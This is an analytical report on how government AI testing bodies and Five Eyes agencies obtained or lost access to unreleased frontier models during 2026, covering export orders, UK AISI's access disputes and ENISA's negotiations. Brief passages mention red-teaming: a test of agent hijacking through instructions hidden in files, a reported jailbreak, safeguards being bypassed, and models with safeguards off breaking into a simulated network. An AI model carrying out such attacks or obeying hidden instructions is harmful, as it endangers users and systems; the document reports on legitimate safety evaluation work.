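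CAISI and UK AISI also came to divide more of the testing between them. On OpenAI's systems, CAISI concentrated on the security of an agent while UK AISI looked at biological safeguards. Each government benefits from the other's testing even if they exchange no secret material, because the developer fixes the flaws that either one finds for everyone. By May 2026, all five major American frontier developers had agreements with CAISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

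### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

No published account appears to describe Canada's Cyber Centre, Australia's ASD or New Zealand's GCSB taking part in a test of an unreleased frontier model. All three agencies have issued advice on AI security with their American and British counterparts, and all joined the public warning of June 2026. That work relies on their knowledge of attackers but does not require them to test anything.

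Canada's Cyber Centre is part of its signals intelligence agency, CSE. The Canadian AI institute runs its research through two bodies outside the intelligence services, the National Research Council and the research organisation CIFAR. Australia's ASD has deep expertise in attacking and defending computer networks, but the UK government says the British and Australian AI institutes will do the cyber research planned under their May 2026 agreement. New Zealand has no AI testing body, though GCSB could advise one if it were set up.

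The Australian Signals Directorate or the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security may be helping with AI tests in secret, though American and British officials have publicly named their agencies as partners in such testing.

### Do the agencies depend on the developers?

The agencies may have less to offer than their reputation suggests. Developers know most about how frontier models work, and much of the other testing expertise is in civilian institutes, universities and small specialist organisations. If so, security agencies often rely on others for expertise, and an alliance between them would do little to explain who can test models well.

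According to NIST's slides, CAISI gets access to private benchmarks through research and data agreements. Its partners include METR, RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. The US government found these outside groups' tests useful even though it has the NSA and 17 national laboratories. In the same slides, NIST asked its advisers how it could recruit AI researchers faster.

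Recruitment is harder because so many suitable people have worked for developers. Collin Burns, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as CAISI's director after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. He had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the post.

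The agencies also need the companies' models. The NSA has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. But parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls.

Events in cryptography at the end of 2026 cast even more doubt on the idea that intelligence agencies hold the scarce skill. Making and breaking codes is the NSA's oldest job, yet AI developers discovered new threats to some current encryption and told the government about them. On 2 December the NSA urged agencies with national security systems to strengthen their encryption and isolate systems they could not fix immediately. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that Anthropic had just announced a method that quantum computers could use against encryption designed to resist them, though such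 threats remain largely hypothetical.

The NSA may have already known about some of these weaknesses and kept quiet. It also helped assess how serious they were. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that they had assessed the findings with the companies and saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The companies had the models and made the discoveries, but the agencies were responsible for secret government systems and were better placed to know which of them were exposed.

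This dependence is real but mutual. Anthropic could not have replaced NNSA's staff by hiring more machine-learning researchers, because the relevant data is secret by law, and the agencies could not have built Claude or the classifier that protects it. The objection is strongest for general testing skill, where a security agency has no obvious advantage, and weakest for knowledge of weapons and hostile states.

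### Where classified knowledge changes a result

Governments can do much of their AI testing without secret information. For instance, CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software to test whether attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in its files. It used AI models to generate thousands of realistic files and later published its improved test code, so an institute in Japan or France could run the same test.

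When AI models are tested on nuclear knowledge, secret information can change the score. Suppose a model gives a confident answer about a weapon component. A physicist who relies on published literature may mark it correct, while an NNSA expert may know that the published version contains an error and that the answer would mislead anyone who followed it. More worryingly, the physicist may dismiss a vague answer that the expert recognises as useful.

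Secret information is more likely to affect how a score should be interpreted in cyber tests. The NSA is well placed to judge whether the challenges resemble the networks that hostile states attack, and therefore where to set the threshold for considering a model dangerous. Its experimental use of Mythos reportedly includes evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A civilian institute could build a practice network but would not know how closely that network matched the real ones.

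Biology and chemistry fall between the two. Universities and non-profits can write good tests of laboratory skill, and organisations such as SecureBio specialise in risks from misuse. Defence laboratories may know which steps past weapons programmes failed at, which would help testers focus on the answers that matter most.

| Kind of test | Documented sources of expertise | What classified knowledge could change |
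|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | NNSA | Whether an answer counts as correct or dangerous |
| State-level hacking | NSA and CISA | The realism of the tasks and the threshold for concern |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Institutes, non-profits and government laboratories | Which steps deserve most attention |
| Strength of safeguards | Institutes and developers | Which requests are dangerous, but seldom how to get round a safeguard |
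| Hijacking of AI agents | CAISI and developers | Usually little |
| Software and general reasoning | METR, universities and institutes | Almost nothing |

Even when a test depends on secrets, an ally may not need to see them. NNSA gives Anthropic general findings without sharing the knowledge behind them, and the US government could similarly tell Australia that a model had crossed its cyber threshold. Australia could then restrict the model or strengthen its defences. However, it would have to trust the American judgement, and its own testers would be no better able to assess the next model.

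## How US decisions cut and restored allied access in 2026

An ally that wants to test American models needs access from their developers, and events in 2026 showed that it may also need the US government's permission. In June the government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models. In September it reportedly asked two developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. By mid-October UK AISI was testing the latest models again.

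These interruptions are a rough natural experiment, because access changed while Five Eyes membership stayed the same all year. Membership alone therefore cannot explain the changes. It might still explain why Britain had so much access before the interruptions, or why it regained access. The comparison is imperfect because the interruptions involved different models and companies, and American policy on AI was changing at the same time.

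### The June order

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The government cited national security authorities and told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Mythos 5 was Anthropic's restricted model, and Fable 5 was a closely related model with stronger safeguards for general release. A US official confirmed that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

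The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil as an export, which is probably why the order was so broad. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

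CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic still disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not reliably comply with a restriction on foreign nationals. Online services usually have a customer's billing location but seldom have a record of their citizenship.

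The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which the company suggested was narrow.

Four days later, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release, and that the models were now unavailable worldwide, including in the United States (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). UK AISI had already carried out its pre-deployment test when the June order cut off use of the models, but the order's terms would have barred British testers from any follow-up work.

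One peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards before the launch. The minister confirmed the testing but not that finding, and it is unclear whether the British results had anything to do with the American order. Another peer asked whether Britain had sought an assurance that Washington would lift the controls once Anthropic fixed the problem. The minister replied that the government was in touch with its American counterpart, but that US export decisions were not hers to discuss.

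The terms Anthropic published contain no exception for allied governments. A British official cleared to read American secrets marked FVEY would still be a foreign national under the order. This counts against the idea that intelligence ties protect access to models. The shutdown is weaker evidence of how Washington treats allies, because Anthropic's American customers and parts of the NSA also lost the models.

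The next day, a group of experts, researchers and citizens in Australia objected to what they saw as a unilateral suspension of allied access. Their *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, two of his ministers and the new Australian institute to act. The letter is evidence of public concern, but it does not show whether the Australian government asked the US government for an exemption.

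### How the models came back

The US government lifted the controls before September. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered American officials more early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which links to the outlet's earlier report. On this account, the company and Washington settled the matter between them. Britain or Australia may have pressed for a settlement in private, but nobody has reported that either took part.

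The settlement also gave the American government early access to more of Anthropic's models, in line with the June executive order. Restoring foreign access to Mythos 5 therefore did not put allies back on an equal footing with the United States for the next model.

Digital Journal reported on 26 June that OpenAI had restricted the limited release of a new model to the United States. This was two weeks after the order to Anthropic, so OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a similar order, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The restriction also doesn't show whether a foreign institute tested the model before launch. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 before foreigners lost access to it, and OpenAI could likewise have allowed a foreign institute to test its model before launch.

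The security agencies kept cooperating during these weeks. The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies signed their joint warning about frontier AI ten days after the order to Anthropic. The five governments agreed on the danger, though the United States controlled who could use the models that posed it.

### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved members of Project Glasswing, but UK AISI did not receive it. According to ITPro, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. ITPro also cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations got access. British officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Less than a week earlier, ministers from the five countries had promised in their August communiqué to work with industry on timely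 access to frontier models.

Anthropic's launch announcement limited the model to a set of US organisations and said the company was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners, as Stan reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Henry de Zoete, by then UK AISI's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter. The institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

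The reason is less certain. NDTV Profit, citing Bloomberg, reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. Anthropic's mention of the US government suggests that officials had some say over who received the model, but does not show that they told the company to exclude the British.

UK AISI's suspension of its own Mythos tests after the incident with real websites may also help explain why the UK went without the model. Either side could have decided that a new, more permissive version should wait. Neither has given this as the reason, and it would not explain why every other foreign organisation also went without the model.

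The institute still had access to some American models. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release "only last week". So in early September one leading American developer was letting the institute test its newest model while another was not. Neither a blanket American ban nor a rule giving Five Eyes members automatic access would have produced this result.

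Differences between the two launches may partly explain the different treatment. OpenAI was preparing Astra for the public, while Mythos 5.1 had relaxed safeguards and went only to approved organisations. Allowing a foreign tester to examine Mythos 5.1 would give another outside body access to a powerful hacking tool, so the government might reasonably be more cautious. American officials may also have finished testing Astra before the British received it. The spokesperson did not say which country tested it first.

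### The request for American testing first

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates American cyber policy. A senior administration official told Politico that the request was meant to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

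This is a coherent reason for testing in sequence. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, each additional organisation that has it adds some risk of a leak or an accident, and the government may want to repair its own systems first. Britain could make the same argument about a British model. The official also gave a simpler reason, that "they're American companies", and described the practice as "our policy with every new frontier model". Both reasons apply to Five Eyes partners as much as to any other foreign country.

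The claim about every new model is hard to assess. UK AISI tested Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, which fits the policy only if American testers went first each time. If they did, the September request may have formalized an existing practice or extended the wait. Otherwise, the policy was newer than the official implied.

According to The Tribune, Politico relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and the senior official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request is fairly well supported because it has sources in both governments, but no one has confirmed it on the record. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet.

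Accounts also differ on how binding the request was. Politico wrote that the White House had "asked" the companies to stop sharing, and said only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Butcher, in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), wrote that the White House had ordered them to stop and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. The difference matters because a company can refuse a request, though refusing would be risky if the same government had used export controls against one of the two companies three months earlier.

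The report came two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly linked the request to these launches in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) and called it a second blow to the institute within a month. No official has confirmed whether UK AISI tested any of the three models before release.

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped its objection and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. Reuters repeated the story but got no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Butcher, citing the Telegraph, writes that the change covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

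Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, partly confirmed this in his speech the next day. He said that Britain had worked with the US government and the developers over the previous few weeks to "retain" access to the most powerful models before release. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost access. Ministers have confirmed a loss only for Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express noted. His speech supports the claim that negotiations took place and succeeded, but the claim that Washington reversed an earlier decision still depends mainly on newspaper reports.

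The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic, so British testing of a Google model is weak evidence that those two companies had resumed sharing. The testing would be better evidence if American officials had quietly made the same request of Google, but nobody has reported that they did.

Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. He based this on conversations he had held and did not mention any treaty or written guarantee.

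Stronger evidence of OpenAI's cooperation came on 1 December, when UK AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, which normally requires the developer's help. In every run they completed, both models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months building. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing per run.

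Zero Energy had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than the testers intended, so the results do not show that the models could break into any well-defended company. They do show that UK AISI had deep access to a newer model than the one it tested in September, but not whether it had that access before release. The institute plans to run the test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). There is no public confirmation that the institute has ever received Mythos 5.1.

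The evidence for each event varies a good deal, and so does what each one meant for the British testers.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Position of UK AISI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Had already tested both | Anthropic's statement and a British minister |
| 26 June | Report of OpenAI's US-only limited release | Unknown | News report |
| 1 September | Launch of Mythos 5.1 | No access | Anthropic's announcement and UK AISI's letter |
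| Early September | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before release | Cabinet Office spokesperson |
| 24 September | Report of the US-first request | New OpenAI and Anthropic models delayed | Unnamed officials in both governments |
| 11–12 October | Report of the reversal, then Narayan's speech | Testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | The Telegraph for the reversal, Narayan for the testing |
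| 1 December | Publication of the Zero Energy tests | Deep access to two OpenAI models | UK AISI |

### How Britain responded

Britain's first response was diplomatic. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying for the reversal. Narayan pointed to a gathering of leading AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and to talks at the United Nations General Assembly. President Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the UN on 22 September, two days before Politico's report, but there is no account of whether they discussed testing.

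On 24 October the British government promised UK AISI an additional £120 million as part of the coming budget, along with £100 million for a national laboratory on AI and biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute can use this money to hire staff and build better tests, but not to get access to a model that a developer or the US government will not release to it.

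A British model would reduce that dependence, but the government has shown little enthusiasm for paying for one. In the June debate, a peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said the institute could train one for millions of pounds. The minister replied that sovereignty was about controlling parts of the supply chain that other countries cannot do without, and pointed to £1.1 billion for AI hardware and £500 million for British AI companies. Control over a vital type of chip might give Britain bargaining power, but that would take years and UK AISI needs access now.

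Legislation is another option. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. They suggest that the institute rely less on early access and do more to support British testing companies and research. In June, a peer had already called for a statutory power to delay or block dangerous models.

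Such a power would help if a company were simply reluctant. It would do much less against an American export order, because the company would have to break either British or American law. The company might withdraw the model from Britain, which would still leave UK AISI with nothing to test.

Burnham made a wider offer on 30 November, when he said he was opening the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries and asked developers to work with it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 to agree on AI safety principles during Britain's presidency in 2027. Britain can share its own staff, software and methods as widely as it likes, but passing on an unreleased American model would still need the developer's consent and, after September, perhaps Washington's.

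### Did the alliance make any difference?

One reading of the year is that intelligence ties gave Britain no protection, because the US government and the companies decide who sees a model. The June order made no exception for allies. The reported reason for holding models back in September was that the companies were American, which applies to every foreign government. Anthropic and OpenAI also treated the British institute differently that month, even though its place in the alliance was the same for both.

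Another interpretation is that Britain's ties to the United States helped it regain access quickly. Access reportedly returned 17 days after Politico's story, which is fast for a dispute between governments over national security. Narayan told reporters that Britain had a long-standing relationship with the United States built on trust. Washington may have relented because American officials already knew that Britain could keep a sensitive system secure, and a country without that record might still lack access.

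The 17 days, however, are counted from one newspaper report to another, and nobody has published the dates of the underlying decisions. For Mythos 5.1, the gap had already lasted 40 days by 11 October and may not have ended. The request was also temporary, since the British only had to wait until the Americans had finished testing. Some of the access might have returned on schedule without any negotiation.

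The quick return of access may have had other causes too. The developers benefit from UK AISI's work, so they had reason to press for its access to be restored. American policy was also becoming more favourable to oversight. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, and Reuters treated the decision on British access as part of a softer stance. Narayan credited meetings and the involvement of ministers, company executives and a king. An intelligence agency might have helped behind the scenes, but neither he nor the press has named one.

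On balance, the evidence favors the first reading. The interruptions show directly that American decisions could override the relationship, at least for a while, whereas the role of intelligence ties in restoring access is inferred from how quickly that happened. Trust between governments could well shorten a dispute even if it doesn't prevent one, and one case involving one ally is too little evidence to rule that out.

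### Records that would settle the question

The most useful record would show who argued for the reversal between 24 September and 11 October, and through which channel. The alliance would deserve much of the credit if the White House reversed its decision after GCHQ asked the NSA to vouch for UK AISI's security, but little if the pressure came from OpenAI and Anthropic or if American testers had simply finished their work.

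The terms of the reversal would also help show whether intelligence ties played a part. Washington may have asked Britain to hold models on approved systems, limit them to cleared staff or share its results first. Britain could easily meet such conditions because it already handles American secrets, so intelligence ties would have helped even if no intelligence official joined the talks. An unconditional reversal would point more towards ordinary politics.

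The Commerce Department's letter and any replies from allied governments would show whether officials considered exempting the four partners in June, and why they did not. Officials may not have thought about allies at all, or they may have decided that Anthropic could not check nationality well enough to apply an exemption, which is a practical problem rather than a judgement about trust.

The written request from September, if there was one, could show whether the White House singled out UK AISI or meant to hold back every foreign tester. UK AISI tests so many unreleased American models that officials might have named it simply because it was the main foreign body affected. The record of the reversal should show which other countries it covered. If Washington restored access for Britain, Canada and Australia but kept Japan and the EU waiting, the alliance would be the most likely explanation.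 If it lifted the restriction for all of them on the same day, Britain's intelligence ties probably had little to do with the reversal.

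## Access inside and outside the alliance compared

The order in which governments and organisations got access to Anthropic's Mythos models only loosely followed Five Eyes membership. When Anthropic first let outsiders use a Mythos model, in April 2026, the American and British governments got access but those of Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not. Those three received defensive access in June, in an expansion that reportedly also reached organisations in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, did not get access until September.

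For most countries outside the alliance, press reports say only that organisations there joined Project Glasswing. Those organisations could be power companies or software firms, so the table does not list their participation as government access.

| Government | Five Eyes member | First reported government access to a Mythos model | Receiving agency | Kind of access | Testing body | Legal power to demand a test |
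|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | April 2026 | NSA, later also CISA | Defensive and evaluation | CAISI | None, testing is voluntary |
| United Kingdom | Yes | April 2026 | UK AISI | Evaluation, with intelligence services also using the model | UK AISI | None, testing is voluntary |
| Canada | Yes | 2 June 2026 | Cyber Centre, part of CSE | Defensive | Canadian AI Safety Institute | None reported |
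| Australia | Yes | June 2026 | National security agencies, probably including ASD | Defensive | Australian AI Safety Institute | Proposed in November 2026 |
| New Zealand | Yes | About 9 June 2026 | National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCSB | Defensive | None | None |
| European Union | No | September 2026 | ENISA | Defensive | AI Office | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| France | No | Unconfirmed, organisations reported in June | Not disclosed | Defensive | INESIA | Through the EU |
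| Germany | No | Unconfirmed, organisations reported in June | Not disclosed | Defensive | Cyber agency BSI does some AI security work | Through the EU |
| Japan | No | Unconfirmed, organisations reported in June | Not disclosed | Defensive | Japan AI Safety Institute | None reported |
| South Korea | No | Unconfirmed, organisations reported in June | Not disclosed | Defensive | Korean AI Safety Institute | Safety duties in law, no known power to demand a test |
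| India | No | Unconfirmed, organisations reported in June | Not disclosed | Defensive | IndiaAI Safety Institute | None reported |
| Singapore | No | None reported | None reported | None reported | Singapore AI Safety Institute | None reported |

### The first two governments

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April with about 50 partners, none from Australia or New Zealand, according to IDM's *Glasswing ANZ Shut Out, But OpenAI Opens a Door*. Before the June expansion, Anthropic had given the model to only two governments, the United States and the United Kingdom, Information Age reported.

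The NSA was using Mythos by April, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had classed Anthropic as a security risk and was trying to block it as a supplier. In July a CISA team was piloting Mythos to search the source code of federal systems for flaws. People familiar with the pilot told Reuters that the model had already found several (Lagonsin, 2026, *CISA uses Anthropic AI to scan federal code for flaws*).

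The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, citing Axios, reports that Britain's intelligence services also had the model in April, through UK AISI. Neither government has confirmed this. If it is right, the intelligence services benefited from UK AISI's relationship with the developer. The usual account, in which intelligence ties bring access to the testers, would then be backwards, at least for this model.

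### Canada, Australia and New Zealand

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but it did not publish a list of either. IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ* reports that the Financial Times named 14 countries, including Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and India. The newspaper's list therefore omits at least two countries, possibly including Singapore. NATO and ENISA were reportedly included in the expansion too. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and no report mentions membership of an intelligence alliance as one of them.

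Canada's case is the best documented. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the same day that the government had joined Glasswing and had access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. In a statement to BetaKit, reported in *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*, he said that access would help the country's cyber defenders understand vulnerabilities, test systems responsibly and protect government services and infrastructure. The systems to be tested were Canada's, whereas Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) describes Canada's involvement as "testing Mythos". Solomon did not mention the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

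Australia's position was unclear for two months. In April a spokesperson for the home affairs minister said the government was "working with" Anthropic and other companies to learn about new vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Australia joins countries trialing Claude Mythos* called this a trial in its headline, though the article said nobody knew whether Australia had the model. It probably did not, since Information Age later reported that Anthropic had briefed Australian agencies that spring without giving them access. In June ASD welcomed the extension of Glasswing to the Australian government and private companies. Anthropic confirmed that Australian organisations would get Mythos Preview but named none of them.

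New Zealand received the same kind of access about a week later. In late May its National Cyber Security Centre told the broadcaster RNZ that it "is not part of Glasswing". It was instead talking to partners and vendors, some of whom had the model, according to Pennington, in *NZ at wild frontier of AI superhacking*. By about 9 June the centre had joined the programme, according to B2B News' *The gap is not theoretical anymore* (2026), which relies on a later RNZ report. B2B News' *The kill switch is real* quotes the centre's head, Catriona Robinson, as saying she expected to use the access to understand the changing threat.

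On 23 June New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre said that it "is accessing frontier AI models", but did not name them. Mythos 5 was unavailable worldwide at the time because of the American order of 12 June. The centre may still have had Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention, or it may have meant other companies' models.

In all three countries, the agencies known or likely to have received the model belong to the Five Eyes signals intelligence system. The alliance may account for this, but the agencies' domestic role could also explain it. Glasswing is a defensive programme, and in these countries the signals agency also runs national cyber defence. A company offering a defensive tool to Ottawa would naturally deal with CSE, whether or not it cared about CSE's foreign partners.

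The timing of access is harder to explain by alliance membership. If intelligence sharing had determined access, Australia, Canada and New Zealand should have received the model in April, along with the United Kingdom. Instead, they joined in the same expansion as organisations in France, Japan and India. India is not a treaty ally of the United States, so Anthropic was willing to give individual organisations access well beyond the United States' closest allies. But China asked for Mythos and was refused, according to a New York Times report that Pennington cites.

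Membership may still have helped the three smaller members in June. All three governments had reported access within about a week of the announcement. ENISA, the only government body outside the alliance whose access has been officially confirmed, waited until September. But French or Japanese agencies may have had the model all along without saying so. Solomon chose to announce Canada's access, and other ministers may have seen no advantage in announcing theirs.

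### ENISA's months of negotiation

ENISA's case shows most clearly how an outsider fares, because much of the negotiation became public. In May, UK AISI had hands-on evaluation access to Mythos and apparently no EU government or company had any, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen, asking for ENISA to be given access to the model. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

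OpenAI was the first to offer the Commission access to one of its new models. The privacy association IAPP reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier then said that once its enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and offered access that weekend. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June. ENISA did not get the model at that point, although some later accounts say it did. An ENISA official said the agency had no active access, and the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. A source told the Brussels news service Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree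 on a framework for "secure access".

The Financial Times reported that the talks also covered how far Anthropic's access to EU systems would extend, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. When an agency uses an outside company's model to search its code, the company may be able to see some of what the model processes. This would worry any government, but it is more awkward for the EU because the Commission also regulates Anthropic.

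The American order then arrived during the talks. Washington lifted it on 30 June, but at first only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. In early July the EU was still negotiating and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. It had sent a delegation to the United States to plan a wider technology dialogue on frontier models, chips and cyber security. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes the EU side as saying its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

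On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was more than three months after the offer and five months after Anthropic unveiled the first Mythos model. Neither ENISA nor UK AISI received the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting.

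OpenAI's models reached ENISA much faster. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency had received GPT-5.6-Cyber earlier. It got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. ENISA was outside the Five Eyes in both cases, so membership cannot explain why one company took a week and the other took months. The American order accounts for part of the difference. The rest seems to come from the companies' policies and how tightly each wanted to control its model.

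The word "testing" could mislead here too, because Techzine says that ENISA's access is explicitly limited to defensive use. That makes it closer to what Canada received than to UK AISI's pre-deployment access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* describes the access as a regulator examining a model, but notes that neither side has said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency received. ENISA would learn much less about what a determined attacker could do from a version with its safeguards on.

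The comparison with Canada is weaker evidence that outsiders are at a disadvantage than the dates suggest. Canada had access ten days before the order, while the EU was still negotiating terms when the order came. But CSE already had secure systems and vetted staff, as signals agencies do, whereas the EU apparently had to design an arrangement from scratch. Those advantages come from having an intelligence agency, which France and Germany also have. A French national agency that applied in June and was still waiting in September would be much better evidence that membership matters.

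### What the EU can demand by law

Unlike any of the five members, the EU can compel developers to give it access to their AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including through its source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. Britain and the United States still rely on developers' consent, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the American order of June did not change this.

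The new power may have strengthened the EU's position in the last weeks of bargaining, but there is too little evidence to credit it for ENISA's success. Access came less than six weeks after enforcement began, and the Commission had threatened in May to use its powers. However, the Commission has not said whether the pressure worked. Anthropic had made its offer two months before the power existed, and OpenAI had cooperated earlier without being forced to.

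The AI Act leaves a gap before release, when UK AISI's access is most valuable. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, and it excludes models still used only for research and development. A developer can therefore finish and test a model in California before the AI Office has a clear right to see it. The same limit could apply to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic released it only to American organisations. The Commission could argue that a model with such wide effects falls under the Act anyway, but it would struggle to win that argument before the next version came out.

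If the AI Office does get access to a model, it could do much of the testing without classified information, as the joint tests of 2024 suggest. An official who finds that a model answers most harmful requests can conclude that its safeguards are poor without an intelligence briefing.

Secret knowledge of what real attackers can already do becomes important when the safeguards are decent and evaluators must judge how much danger remains. Without it, the AI Office would have to guess where to set its threshold or accept the developer's judgement, although the law was meant to make the Office less dependent on the developer.

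Some of this knowledge exists inside the EU. France has nuclear weapons, and several member states have capable intelligence services. But the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the AI Office can't order French or German agencies to hand over what they know. Its problem is similar to that of an institute outside the Five Eyes, except that the reluctant governments are EU members.

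ENISA's latest assessment, which covers the two years up to July 2026, again rates the cyber threat facing the EU as "substantial". That rating leaves AI out for now because the agency is still working out its effect, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Organisations that run essential services scored only 26.30 out of 100 for sharing information with each other, so even unclassified warnings are poorly shared. These weaknesses may result from analysis and habit as much as from secrecy, since American agencies have extensive access to classified information and are also still working out how to measure AI's effect on hacking.

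Staffing is another constraint. The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. Taralej's Bulgarian article *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки* reports that in October the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for information about security risks and possible copyright violations. A team of that size could need some time to read the replies before it evaluated anything.

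### Why Britain was ahead

UK AISI is the only foreign government body publicly known to have tested Mythos before its release, and it had the first version two months before the rest of the alliance. Five Eyes membership therefore does not correctly predict which countries got access. Intelligence ties could still explain Britain's lead if it is closer to Washington than the other three members are, as the sharing of nuclear secrets suggests. But that explanation would rest on the relationship between two countries and depend little on the alliance.

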